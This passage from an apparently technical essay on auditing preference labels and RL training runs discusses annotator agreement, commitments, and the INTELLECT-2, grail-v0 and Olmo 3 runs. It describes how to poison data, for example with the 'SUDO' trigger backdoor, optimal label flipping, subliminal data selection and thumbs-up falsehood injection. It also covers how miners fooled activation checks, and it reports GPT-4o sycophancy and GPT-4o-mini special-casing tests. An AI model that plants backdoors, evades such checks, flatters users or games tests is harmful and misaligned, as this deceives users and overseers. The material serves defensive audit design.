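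The developer may also need to document how an honest reference was made. When possible, Rafailov and colleagues use the model that wrote the labelled responses as the reference. If it isn't available, they train a substitute on the preferred responses. In that case the labels enter training twice, first through the reference and then through the loss, so the developer needs a transcript of both stages.

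Apart from this, DPO is much easier to replay than a run with rollouts. The responses and labels exist before training starts, so the developer can commit to all of them at once. In the code that Lambert reproduces, the reference contributes only its log-probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses, which is two numbers per pair. Storing these numbers would take about half a megabyte for 66,000 pairs, the number DeepSeek used to train R1's helpfulness reward model. The auditor can recompute them with one pass of the reference over the dataset, then replay any step as ordinary supervised training.

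## What can be proved about human preference labels

A preference label records which of two responses a person preferred. Reward models and DPO both learn from these labels. Lambert notes that reasoning models also get a large amount of training on human feedback, although their main training uses rewards that a program can check.

An auditor can rerun a checker or a reward model and compare the scores, but can't check a human label this way. Another person would only give a second opinion, and even the original annotator may answer differently the next time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people judged 75 comparisons again after three days and chose the same response 68% of the time. Where they had first called one response only slightly better, the figure was 58.6%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

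### From an annotator's choice to the policy's weights

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors read written instructions and ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so ranking nine responses gives 36 labels. OpenAI trained the reward model to minimise the same loss as DPO on each pair, but with the model's own scores $r(x,y)$ in place of $\hat r(x,y)$. If $m$ is the margin by which the preferred response outscores the rejected one, each label pushes $m$ up with weight $\sigma(-m)$.

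Suppose the reward model currently scores two responses 1.0 and 0.5. A label favouring the first widens the gap with weight $\sigma(-0.5) = 0.38$, while the opposite label narrows it with weight $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$. The two weights always add up to 1, so reversing a label changes the push on the gap by the same amount whatever the current scores are.

The trained reward model scores the policy's rollouts. If enough reversed labels swapped the scores of a pair of rollouts, GRPO's advantages for the pair would change from (1, −1) to (−1, 1). InstructGPT used PPO, and its critic started as a copy of the reward model, so the labels influenced the baseline as well as the reward.

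### How often annotators agree

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) reports that annotators who compared two summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed among themselves 73% of the time. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best annotators on the easiest. When the researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%, though discussion can also lead people to copy each other. Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.6% agreement among the annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data, and 77.3% among a separate group hired without a screening test.

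More recent figures for simple agreement are slightly higher. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement between people on 300 comparisons. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people working without language-model tools reproduced 81% and 76% of the original human labels in two tests.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports weaker agreement in two datasets that have several annotators per pair. It uses weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref, where about 39% of pairs had diverging preferences, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

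Published figures can be much higher because developers often filter the labels before measuring agreement. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that kappa for helpfulness scores rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality control, which included keeping only the three annotators who agreed most, out of up to five. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.890 for a newer dataset, after a similar selection and after dropping pairs on which those three disagreed widely.

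Keeping only the three labels that agree most can produce agreement even when annotators choose at random. If five people each flip a coin to choose between two responses, at least three will choose the same one, so the three who agree most will agree perfectly. The effect is weaker in HelpSteer3-Preference, whose annotators chose among six grades of preference. To measure how often honest annotators agree, an auditor therefore also needs the labels that the developer discarded.

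Very high agreement may also be a sign that a model did the labeling. In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people who worked with a model and retrieved examples matched the original labels 93% and 84% of the time, much more often than people who worked alone.

### Five claims about a set of labels

A developer who says "people labelled this data according to our instructions, and we trained the reward model on it" is making five claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

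#### The labels existed by a certain date

The developer can publish a Merkle root of the labels before training the reward model. Publishing one root for the response pairs before annotators see them and another for each day's labels as they arrive would be better. Each label's record should include digests of the prompt and both responses, the order in which the annotator saw the responses, the choice, and the version of the instructions.

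A timestamp stops the developer from editing labels after seeing how they affect the reward model. It doesn't show who made the labels, so a developer who invents them before the deadline still passes this test.

#### They came from particular people

Each annotator could sign their labels with their own cryptographic key. But a developer could easily create many keys and sign every label itself, so someone else has to vouch that each key belongs to a different, real person.

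The company that hires the annotators is the obvious choice to certify their keys. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI and a translation company called Translated recruited and managed more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions. An auditor could compare the vendor's pay records with the number of labels under each key and interview a few randomly chosen annotators. The dataset has about 40,000 pairs with at least three labels each, or roughly 20 labels per person, so faking the payroll would mean inventing thousands of people, which would still be possible if the vendor cooperated.

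#### They did not paste in a model's answer

This claim is the hardest to support, because a real, paid annotator can ask a chatbot which response is better and sign its answer.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed answers produced by a language model. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that newer researchers miss some cases. The survey also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment platform, said that they used language models for open-ended questions, and a 2023 estimate of 30% to 40% for text production. (Nine of the 155 researchers admitted to using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.)

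These rates are for writing, and the rate for choosing between two responses could be higher or lower. Choosing honestly takes less time than writing honestly, but a click leaves less evidence of machine use because it has no writing style. The researchers most often recognised machine-written answers by their style or by how fast they arrived.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues banned language-model tools and asked annotators to justify every label in 10 to 50 words. An auditor can examine these justifications, but a model can write them too, and Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell whether a person or a model wrote a piece of crowdsourced text.

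Agreement rates don't help show whether people produced the labels either. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers tasks in which annotators sort texts into categories. Agreement between models and people closely tracked agreement among people, while 165 online workers agreed with the human coders less than the models did. An auditor who treated low agreement as a sign of cheating would therefore be more likely to suspect honest workers than models.

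The best available evidence probably comes from physical controls. Annotators could work in a supervised room, on computers without outside access, while a vendor or auditor records the conditions. This is expensive and can't establish anything about existing labels.

#### They followed the declared instructions

An auditor can test this by giving the same pairs and instructions to new annotators. But the instructions may be more than one document. InstructGPT's researchers answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and they screened candidates partly by how often they agreed with the researchers' own labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats this as an example of annotators extending the developer's preferences. The commitment for such a project has to cover the chat log and the screening test.

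Annotators' priorities can also differ between stages of a project. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first when collecting training labels, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in their final evaluations. An auditor who used the evaluation rules to check the training labels would count many honest labels as wrong. The wording of the guidelines matters too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a study in which paraphrasing them lowered kappa from 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators confirmed that the task was the same.

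Annotators can also follow instructions faithfully without having a preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often form an opinion on the spot, and that "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. They accept that judgements are likely to be stable when one response is clearly better. But when they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who can decide whom to exclude as unreliable after seeing the labels therefore has considerable control over the result, and should commit to an exclusion rule before the labels come in.

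#### The reward model learned from exactly these labels

The easiest claim to prove is that the committed labels were used to train the policy's reward model, because an auditor can replay that training and link the resulting model to the policy through chained commitments. The auditor should also check that every committed label was either used in training or discarded under a declared rule.

The commitment should also list the random seeds for training the reward model and say how the developer will choose among the resulting models. Stiennon and colleagues trained each reward model with between 3 and 10 seeds and kept the version that did best on held-out data, because the order of the data and the initial weights affected the results. Without this commitment, a dishonest developer could train ten reward models on the same honest labels and keep whichever one favoured some hidden behaviour.

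### The re-labelling test

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the common assumption that one annotator's label is a random draw from the preferences of a population. If 84% of people prefer the first of two responses, about one honest label in six goes against the majority, and two annotators agree with probability $0.84^2 + 0.16^2 = 0.73$, which is close to the rate in the early studies.

A single disagreement is therefore weak evidence of tampering, so the auditor has to look at the total number of disagreements. If a developer has reversed 1% of the labels, a label that a new annotator disputes has only a 2.7% chance of having been reversed.

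Suppose honest labels match a fresh opinion 73% of the time, and the developer has reversed a fraction $f$ of them. A reversed label matches only 27% of the time, so the expected agreement is

$$0.73(1-f) + 0.27f = 0.73 - 0.46f$$

Write $p_0 = 0.73$ and $p_1 = 0.73 - 0.46f$. If the auditor accepts a 5% chance of accusing an honest developer and wants an 80% chance of catching a dishonest one, the number of fresh labels needed is about

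$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{0.46f}\right)^2$$

| Share of labels reversed | Expected agreement | Fresh labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 25 |
| 10% | 68.4% | 600 |
| 5% | 70.7% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 72.5% | 58,000 |
| 0.5% | 72.8% | 231,000 |

The top row also describes a developer who made up every label by flipping a coin, since about half the labels would be the opposite of an honest annotator's choice. Collecting fresh labels for an afternoon would expose this. But if the developer generated the labels with a language model that agreed with people as often as people agree with each other, the expected agreement would stay at 73%, and no number of fresh labels would reveal that the originals were made up.

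Money is not the main obstacle to detecting smaller changes. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* earned $14 an hour in sessions of about 30 minutes, with 15 pairs prepared for each person. At that rate, a label costs about 47 cents and 58,000 labels cost about $27,000, although specialists would charge more.

The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows the honest rate exactly. Ouyang and colleagues' figure of 72.6% has a margin of 1.5 points either way, and reversing 3.3% of the labels lowers agreement by the same 1.5 points. An auditor relying on that figure could miss a change of this size no matter how many labels they collected.

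They could instead get two new labels for each pair, and compare how often the new labels match each other with how often they match the recorded label. This measures the honest rate on the same pairs but needs about twice as many new labels. It still assumes that the new annotators resemble the original ones, and agreement rates in Ouyang and colleagues' screened and unscreened groups differed by nearly five points.

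### Small edits that change a model

The smallest changes in the table are large enough to matter. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulated a malicious annotator who added the word "SUDO" to some prompts and marked the more harmful response as better. Altering 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer response from 75% to 44% when the word was present. Without the word, accuracy stayed normal even with 10% of the data altered, so an ordinary test of the reward model would not have revealed the tampering.

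By the calculation above, detecting a 0.5% change takes 231,000 fresh labels, more than five times the number of conversations in that dataset. Getting the backdoor into the policy took a larger change, about 5% of the data, which 2,300 fresh labels would probably reveal. A smaller change was enough when the attack covered a single harmful topic or training lasted longer.

Later studies describe smaller or better-hidden changes. *SAFER* (2025) cites attacks that manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of labels, and others that planted backdoors under DPO with 0.5% poisoned data. *GREAT* (2025) reports that 1% to 5% is enough for several kinds of attack, and studies backdoors that also respond to triggers absent from the poisoned data. An auditor couldn't find these backdoors by searching for one suspicious word. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a training platform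 that reverses labels only on a chosen topic, which gives the reward model false preferences on that topic.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out how an attacker can choose which labels to flip. They studied DPO with a simplified policy that scores each response by a weighted sum of fixed features. Flipping a label then shifts the gradient by a vector that doesn't depend on the policy's current weights, for the same reason that the two pushes in the earlier example add up to 1. The attacker computes this vector for every label and looks for the smallest set of labels whose combined shift makes training end at the policy the attacker wants.

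Finding the smallest set is computationally hard in general, so Yang, Xu and Lai developed approximate methods. They also proved that an attack needs at least

$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger \rVert}{2\beta}$$

reversed labels, where $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the honest loss at the attacker's target and $\beta$ is DPO's KL coefficient. With $\lVert g^\dagger \rVert = 20$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is 100 labels, whether the dataset has a thousand pairs or a million. In a real language model the shifts change as the weights change, so neither the attack nor the lower bound carries over directly.

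*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) contrasts attacks that flip existing labels with attacks that add new pairs. An earlier theoretical result suggests that the second kind may need a large number of added pairs. A dishonest developer can do both, and also controls the prompts and responses, which an annotator usually doesn't.

An auditor who suspects a particular topic may need far fewer fresh labels than the table suggests. If all 212 altered labels fall among 1,000 pairs about that topic, 21% of the labels on those pairs are false, and about 140 fresh labels would be enough. But the auditor would have to guess the topic, and testing hundreds of topics requires a stricter threshold for each to avoid false accusations.

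#### Choosing among true labels

A developer can also steer the reward model without altering any label. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes experiments with a method called logit-linear selection. A "teacher" model processes each labelled pair twice, once with an instruction that describes a trait, such as flattering the user, and once without. The method measures how much the instruction increases the teacher's preference for the response that the label favours, and keeps the pairs with large increases.

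The researchers selected 25,000 pairs in this way from 740,000 existing ones. DPO training on the selected pairs increased sycophancy or misalignment in every model they tested, compared with training on a random subset. According to the earlier work that introduced the method, the selected pairs look unrelated to the trait. If people re-labelled the pairs, they would agree with the original labels at the normal rate, because every label is genuine.

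The remedy is to commit to all 740,000 pairs and to the rule for choosing among them. An auditor can also examine the selected data directly. The same paper presents SALVE, which uses text optimisation to describe such hidden effects in words, and reports that SALVE detected the traits in the selected preference data.

### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data

Some labels come from a product's users instead of paid annotators. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

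In a longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its offline evaluations had generally looked good, and users in a small test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

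A complete set of proofs about those ratings would not have prevented this. The account gives no reason to doubt that the ratings were real, or that OpenAI used them as it intended. A transcript would have shown that the specification had gained a new reward term, and how much weight that term had relative to the others. An auditor could then have asked what the new term encouraged.

User ratings also come with less evidence than paid labels. There are no pay records, usually no instructions to check the ratings against, and no practical way to ask the same person again. The developer controls both the accounts and the logs, so it could create fake users.

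A few hundred ratings might be enough to plant false information in a model. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows how an ordinary user could do it. The user asks the model to flip a coin and reply with either a true statement or a false one, then gives a thumbs-up whenever the false one appears. In experiments on invented creatures and objects, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker. The researchers inserted these examples directly to test the limits of the method. The trained model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended ones, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

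One defence is to limit each user's influence. Ouyang and colleagues accepted at most 200 prompts from any one user, but 200 is also the number of poisoned examples in that experiment. A per-user limit also does little to stop a developer who can open a thousand accounts.

### Labels written by a model

When a language model writes the preference labels, an auditor can recompute them as it would a judge's scores, if the developer made the same commitments. An auditor without the random seeds could mistake honest labels for false ones, because *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that identical runs of the same judges at a sampling temperature of 0.7 agreed with a kappa of only 0.39.

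Some datasets use both language models and human guidance to produce labels, as *Skywork-Reward-V2* does. The record for each label should then state what the model proposed and what the person changed.

Recomputing a label shows which model produced it, but the label may still serve a hidden purpose. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) asked a neutral student model to continue lists of numbers, with five attempts per prompt. A judge, another copy of the same model, scored each attempt by how much more likely the judge was to produce it when instructed that it loved a certain animal. The highest-scoring attempt was labeled preferred and the lowest-scoring one rejected.

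After training on these pairs, the student favoured the judge's animal more than a control model did, and training on the reversed labels had the opposite effect. The numbers had nothing to do with animals, and each label carried a single bit. The effect varied across the three animals and was weakest for pandas. The main experiments relied on the judge's exact probabilities instead of written verdicts.

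An auditor who had the judge's instructions would have seen the declaration of love for cats. If the developer had instead trained the preference into the judge's weights, the instructions would not show it, and the auditor would get the same labels when recomputing them. To find the preference, the auditor would then need the judge's training history.

### Annotators' privacy

The strongest evidence for human labels is also the most intrusive. Pay records contain names, supervised rooms involve surveillance, and a labeler's choices on political, medical or sexual topics can reveal a lot about them.

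An auditor doesn't need most of this. The vendor can give each annotator a pseudonym for the project and keep the list of names, and the auditor can inspect a random sample of the pay records at the vendor's office. The developer can put the choice and the annotator's signed pseudonym in separate branches of the Merkle tree, each with its own random string. Replaying the reward model's training then reveals the choices in a batch without showing which came from the same person. A group signature would give annotators more privacy by proving that some member of an approved group signed a label without revealing which member.

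Some labels are also personal in content. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people judged responses to their own past ChatGPT questions, and some of the responses drew on profiles with details such as age, occupation and location. The researchers removed identifying information from the data. But a stranger can't judge whether a response uses someone else's memories well, so an auditor could check a label only by asking the same person again.

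Annotators may also ask the developer to delete their data. Once the label and its random string are gone, nobody can learn anything about the choice from the published digest, but the auditor can no longer replay any training step that used the label. A developer who expects such requests could have an auditor replay the reward model's training soon after it finishes, while all the labels still exist.

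## Auditing a whole run, with published runs as tests

An auditor checking a complete run has to combine the checks on rewards, baselines, references and labels into one procedure. The order of the checks affects how the auditor can interpret a failure. If an update doesn't replay, the auditor can conclude little until they have confirmed that the opened files are the ones the developer committed to.

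### The order of checks

The auditor can work through a run as follows:

1. Hash every opened file and compare it with the published digest. The first recorded weights must match the declared starting model, and the last must match the model that the developer released.
2. Compare the dates, and confirm that the developer committed to every object before using it.
3. Draw steps at random, using a number that nobody could have known when the developer committed.
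4. For each of these steps, recompute the rewards, then the baselines and advantages, then any KL terms.
5. Replay the weight update with the recorded values, and compare the result with the next committed weights.

For the random draw, Su and colleagues compute a seed from the commitments themselves:

$$\text{seed} = H(\text{"audit"} \,\|\, \text{root of final model} \,\|\, \text{root of training states} \,\|\, \text{public randomness})$$

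The public randomness could be a later blockchain hash. The training states form a single list, and each stretch of training starts from the state where the previous one ended. Without that rule, a provider could choose a convenient starting point for each stretch.

The first mismatch helps locate a fault. If the rewards match but the advantages don't, the two sides probably used different normalisation or a different group of rollouts. If everything matches except the new weights, the likely causes are the optimiser, the token mask or an undeclared term in the loss.

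The auditor can't avoid this work by training a second model and comparing the two. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that honest runs from different random starting weights end with different, equally valid weights. A comparison works only because the developer has committed to the starting weights and seeds.

### How many scores to check

Suppose a fraction $f$ of the recorded scores is false and the auditor rechecks $k$ scores at random. The probability of finding at least one false score is

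$$1 - (1-f)^k$$

With $f$ = 1% and $k$ = 300, this is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or 95%. The result depends on the fraction of false scores but not on the length of the run, so 300 checks work as well on a billion scores as on a million.

| Share of false scores | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 30,000 |
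| 0.005% | 1.5% | 60,000 |

The last row corresponds to 50 false scores in a run of a million rollouts. A developer who wants to plant one narrow behaviour may not need many more. Rando and Tramèr's backdoor in a reward model took 212 altered conversations.

The chance of finding a false score also depends on whether the auditor draws single scores or whole steps. Suppose the million rollouts come from 1,000 steps of 1,000 rollouts each, and the auditor checks 30 whole steps. If the 50 false scores are in 50 different steps, the auditor has a 79% chance of finding one. If they are all in the same step, the chance is 3%. Drawing 30,000 single scores from the whole run gives a 78% chance in both cases. Recomputing a program's reward requires only the response and the checker's inputs, so the auditor can check these rewards by drawing many single scores, and replay a smaller number of whole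 steps.

When the checker is a simple answer matcher, the auditor could rerun it on every rollout. Automatic searches of the rollout text are also practical at scale. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes internal audits every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 training sessions, across 147 environments. The audits searched for commands that read the grader's files, sessions with more than one final result, and large clusters of sessions with exactly the same score. Such a cluster usually means the policy has found a constant answer that earns that score. An outside auditor could run similar searches on committed rollouts.

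Fines can't easily make up for a low chance of detection. Su and colleagues have the provider pay a deposit, part of which it loses if it fails the audit. Let $V$ be what successful cheating is worth, $p$ the chance of detection and $\eta$ the chance that an honest provider fails. Leaving aside the provider's fee and any savings in computation, their condition says that the loss must exceed

$$\frac{(1-p)\,V}{p - \eta}$$

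If $V$ is \$10 million and $\eta$ is 0.5%, the fine must be at least about \$530,000 when $p$ is 95% and nearly \$1 billion when $p$ is 1.5%.

More checks also mean more false alarms. When Su and colleagues reused a tolerance in new settings, it rejected 0.055% of honest stretches of training on average and 1.1% in the worst case. Over 300 checks, an honest developer would have a 15% chance of failing at least once at the average rate and a 96% chance at the worst-case rate.

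### Telling a bug from deceit

Some failures are unintentional, because chips occasionally corrupt data without reporting an error. Peigné and colleagues cite about one such error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, or 100 to 1,000 in a pretraining run of ten million GPU-hours. They list distinguishing these errors from deliberate changes as an open problem, because a cheater could make changes at the natural error rate.

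False rewards leave more evidence, because honest recording errors should be unrelated to what a response says. Suppose the auditor finds 14 wrong scores, and all 14 favour responses that contain a certain phrase. If each error were equally likely to favour or disfavour the phrase, this would happen about once in 16,000 times. But an auditor who searches thousands of phrases will find some patterns by luck, so they should test any suspected pattern on a fresh sample of scores.

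Missing settings can also make an honest run look false. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes outsiders re-running the post-training of OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, with Ai2's public code. The version they used averages the supervised fine-tuning loss by default, but Ai2's public log shows that its own run summed the loss. Without that log, an auditor who relied on the default might have suspected Ai2 of changing something.

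It may remain unclear whether an error was deliberate, since a developer can plant one that looks careless. Either way, the remedy can be for the developer to go back to the last checkpoint before the error and repeat the run from there.

### INTELLECT-2

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a reinforcement-learning run in which outside contributors did most of the computing. The company Prime Intellect used GRPO to train QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, on mathematics and coding tasks. At each step, contributors' machines, called workers, generated 16 responses to each of 256 prompts. Validators checked the responses, and a trusted cluster updated the weights.

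The workers also computed the rewards by running the policy's programs against unit tests on their own machines, then reported the rewards and advantages. The validators checked only that these numbers fell within set bounds. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, so a worker could report a wrong answer as correct and stay within the bounds.

The reward also included a penalty of 0.0003 for each token by which a response missed its target length. A correct response scored 0.4 if it missed by 2,000 tokens and −0.2 if it missed by 4,000. Bounds wide enough to accept these correctly computed scores would also accept many false ones.

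TOPLOC, the activation check described earlier, covered a different question. It showed that the right weights had processed the text. The validators also checked that:

- the worker had answered its assigned prompts, which followed from a seed based on the worker's address, the step and its number of earlier submissions
- each response had either reached the maximum length or ended with a stop token to which the policy gave a probability above 0.1
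- the token probabilities looked like those of text that the policy had written itself.

None of these checks ties a response to a particular random seed, so a worker could generate several responses to its assigned prompt and choose which to upload. This would give it the same power as discarding rollouts.

The validators had to trust all the work done on the training cluster. The cluster computed the old policy's probabilities itself, because the text-generation software's probabilities were numerically unstable. It used the weights from the start of the current step, although the weights that generated the rollouts were at least two steps older. An auditor who used the older weights would get different PPO ratios. Each checkpoint had a SHA-256 digest so that workers could detect corrupted downloads, but the validators didn't replay any weight updates.

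The validators could have narrowed the gap in the rewards with little extra work by rescoring the responses they were already sampling. They had the responses, and Prime Intellect published the tasks and checkers.

### grail-v0

Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a similar system, in which contributors called miners write the rollouts and a central trainer updates the model. Here the validators do recompute the reward for a sample of rollouts, and they also check the prompt, the activations and the probability of each token. A false score in a sampled rollout would fail this check.

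The activation check uses a four-byte fingerprint at each of 16 tokens. Templar Research puts the chance of guessing one fingerprint at 0.16%, and the chance of guessing all 16 at about one in $2^{148}$. These figures treat all fingerprint values as equally likely, but each value is a weighted sum of 32 numbers and tends to fall near zero. A forger's odds are therefore better, though still negligible.

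Miners found ways around the activation check once the network was running. Some wrote responses with a smaller model, then ran the correct model over the text to get valid fingerprints. Others changed the first few tokens of a response to include the answer. In the second attack, the final answer and the reward are both correct, but the update teaches the policy to rely on a hint it didn't produce. Templar Research responded by checking whether too many tokens were improbable under the correct model, both in the whole response and near its start.

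The penalties depend on how reliable each check is. A miner who fails the activation check is immediately banned for about two hours, because that check almost never gives a false alarm. The token-probability check sometimes fails honest miners, so a miner is banned only if a large share of their sampled rollouts fail it.

The system works in windows of about six minutes, and the trainer learns from one window's rollouts while the validators are still checking them. A trusted miner's false rewards can therefore affect the weights before anyone detects them. Templar Research says the damage would be limited to one window and that such delays didn't destabilise training in its experiments. A stable run could still contain updates from false rewards, so a transcript would have to record which rollouts failed validation after the trainer had used them.

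As in INTELLECT-2, the trainer's own work is trusted without being checked. Each window produces three to four times as many rollouts as the trainer can use. The trainer drops groups in which all rewards are equal, ranks the others partly by reward per token, and keeps the highest-ranked. An auditor would need the discarded groups to check this selection. The auditor would not need to check a critic or a reference policy, because grail-v0 has no critic and uses a small bonus for varied output instead of a KL penalty.

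### Olmo 3

Unlike those two runs, Olmo 3, which Ai2 released in November 2025, learned from preference labels. (Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* announced a newer fully open model in December 2026, but Ai2 trained it entirely in simulated search environments.) Like Tülu 3, Ai2's earlier recipe, Olmo 3 goes through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on preference pairs, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

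Ai2's *Olmo 3* says the institute has released the entire "model flow". Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a newsletter post from the team, says this includes all training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks the preference data for the DPO stage into three sets:

- 125,000 "delta learning" pairs, in which a fixed rule prefers a stronger model's response to a weaker model's
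- 125,000 pairs for which GPT-4.1 selected the winning and losing responses from a pool of 23 open models
- 10,000 pairs of multi-turn conversations.

An auditor can recompute the first set's labels from the record of which model wrote each response. The auditor has to accept the GPT-4.1 labels as published, because that judge is a closed model. Models or rules produced these labels, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether they came from real people.

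The reference policy for DPO is normally the checkpoint the stage starts from, so an auditor could repeat the whole stage on all 260,000 pairs. An auditor who starts from the beginning doesn't need a saved optimiser state.

The selection of pairs is harder to check. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report, describes how Ai2's first attempts to modernise the OLMo 2 data brought no improvement, and how it later adopted pairs with a stronger contrast between the two responses. Ai2 also controlled for length, because the unfiltered data favoured longer responses. These are ordinary development choices, but the auditor would also need the rejected versions of the dataset to rule out selection for a hidden trait.

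The reinforcement-learning stage needs rollouts and their rewards, which aren't on Interconnects' list. Public code at least shows the rules. The outsiders who re-ran OLMo 2 used Ai2's scripts with a KL penalty, estimated with $k_3$, that compared the policy with a frozen copy of the stage's starting model. A response that didn't end with a stop token earned 0, even if its answer was correct.

### What the three runs make checkable

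In the table below, "recomputable" means validators recomputed an item during the run or outsiders could do so from published material. "Committed only" means a fixed value exists, but others have to accept it as given. "Missing" means the run's description gives neither.

| Object | INTELLECT-2 | grail-v0 | Olmo 3, preference stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | Recomputable | Recomputable | Committed only |
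| Model that processed the text | Recomputable, on samples | Recomputable, on samples | Committed only |
| Random seeds for the text | Missing; statistical check only | Missing; statistical check only | Not needed for replay |
| Rewards or labels | Committed only | Recomputable, on samples | About half recomputable; GPT-4.1's labels committed only |
| Advantages | Committed only | Recomputable from the group's rewards | Not used |
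| Reference policy | Committed only | Not used | Recomputable |
| Weight updates | Committed only | Committed only | Recomputable by repeating the stage |

All three offer little evidence of dates beyond the histories of their public code. Git, the usual system for tracking code, identifies each commit by a hash of its contents, but the person who makes the commit can set its date. An auditor would need an independent record of when the code became public.

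### Auditing a developer that keeps its model secret

A commercial developer may not want to publish its weights or data. It could open samples to a trusted auditor, train on hardware that signs a record of what it ran, or produce zero-knowledge proofs.

Opening samples keeps most of the text private, but it doesn't keep the model private. The auditor can recompute a reward computed by a program with only the response and the checker, including its tests or reference answer, but needs all the weights and the optimiser state to replay even one update. Su and colleagues' protocol doesn't keep data private during disputes either. The developer would probably insist that the auditor replay updates on a secured machine and take away only the results.

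Attested hardware uses a chip that signs a statement of which program it ran on which input. This would suit reward programs because the chip could sign every score, so the auditor wouldn't have to rely on a sample. But the developer has to set this up before the run, and the auditor has to trust the chip's maker. Su and colleagues cite recent work showing that AI workloads on such hardware can still be attacked. Peigné and colleagues object that a handful of companies control the designs, and they estimate that custom chips for verification would take six to ten years.

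Zero-knowledge proofs would keep the weights private and wouldn't require trust in a chip maker. For a pretraining run of a 405-billion-weight model, Peigné and colleagues estimate that proving one operation would cost about \$12 and proving a complete step about \$14,000. They suggest about 10,600 challenges, nearly all of them small, for a total of \$326,000, instead of proving 300 complete steps for \$4.2 million. These figures are projections for a system that doesn't exist yet.

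Their design also hides too much for this purpose, because the auditor sees only a digest of the training specification. In reinforcement learning, that specification would contain the reward rule, so a proof could show that the developer followed the rule without revealing what it rewards. The developer could fix this by committing to the specification as a Merkle tree, which would let it reveal the reward rule while keeping the architecture secret.

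For now, only a trusted auditor with access to samples and a secured machine could check most of a reinforcement-learning run. The developer could add signed scores or proofs for individual objects, such as a secret reward model.

### What a perfect audit leaves unknown

Even if every check passes, the auditor may not know what the model learned. Olmo 3's preference data were public from the start. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, published nine months later, reports that the 7-billion-weight model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during the preference stage and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on the GPT-4.1 pairs alone led to a lower rate than training on the delta-learning pairs alone. Researchers had to train models on different parts of the data and compare their behaviour to find this, because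 recomputing the labels would not have revealed it.

Another experiment shows that a model can learn to cheat from examples in which every answer is honest. Researchers wrote prompts that each contained a coding problem and its test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong one as a special case, which counted as cheating. They told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and it cheated in 28% of its responses.

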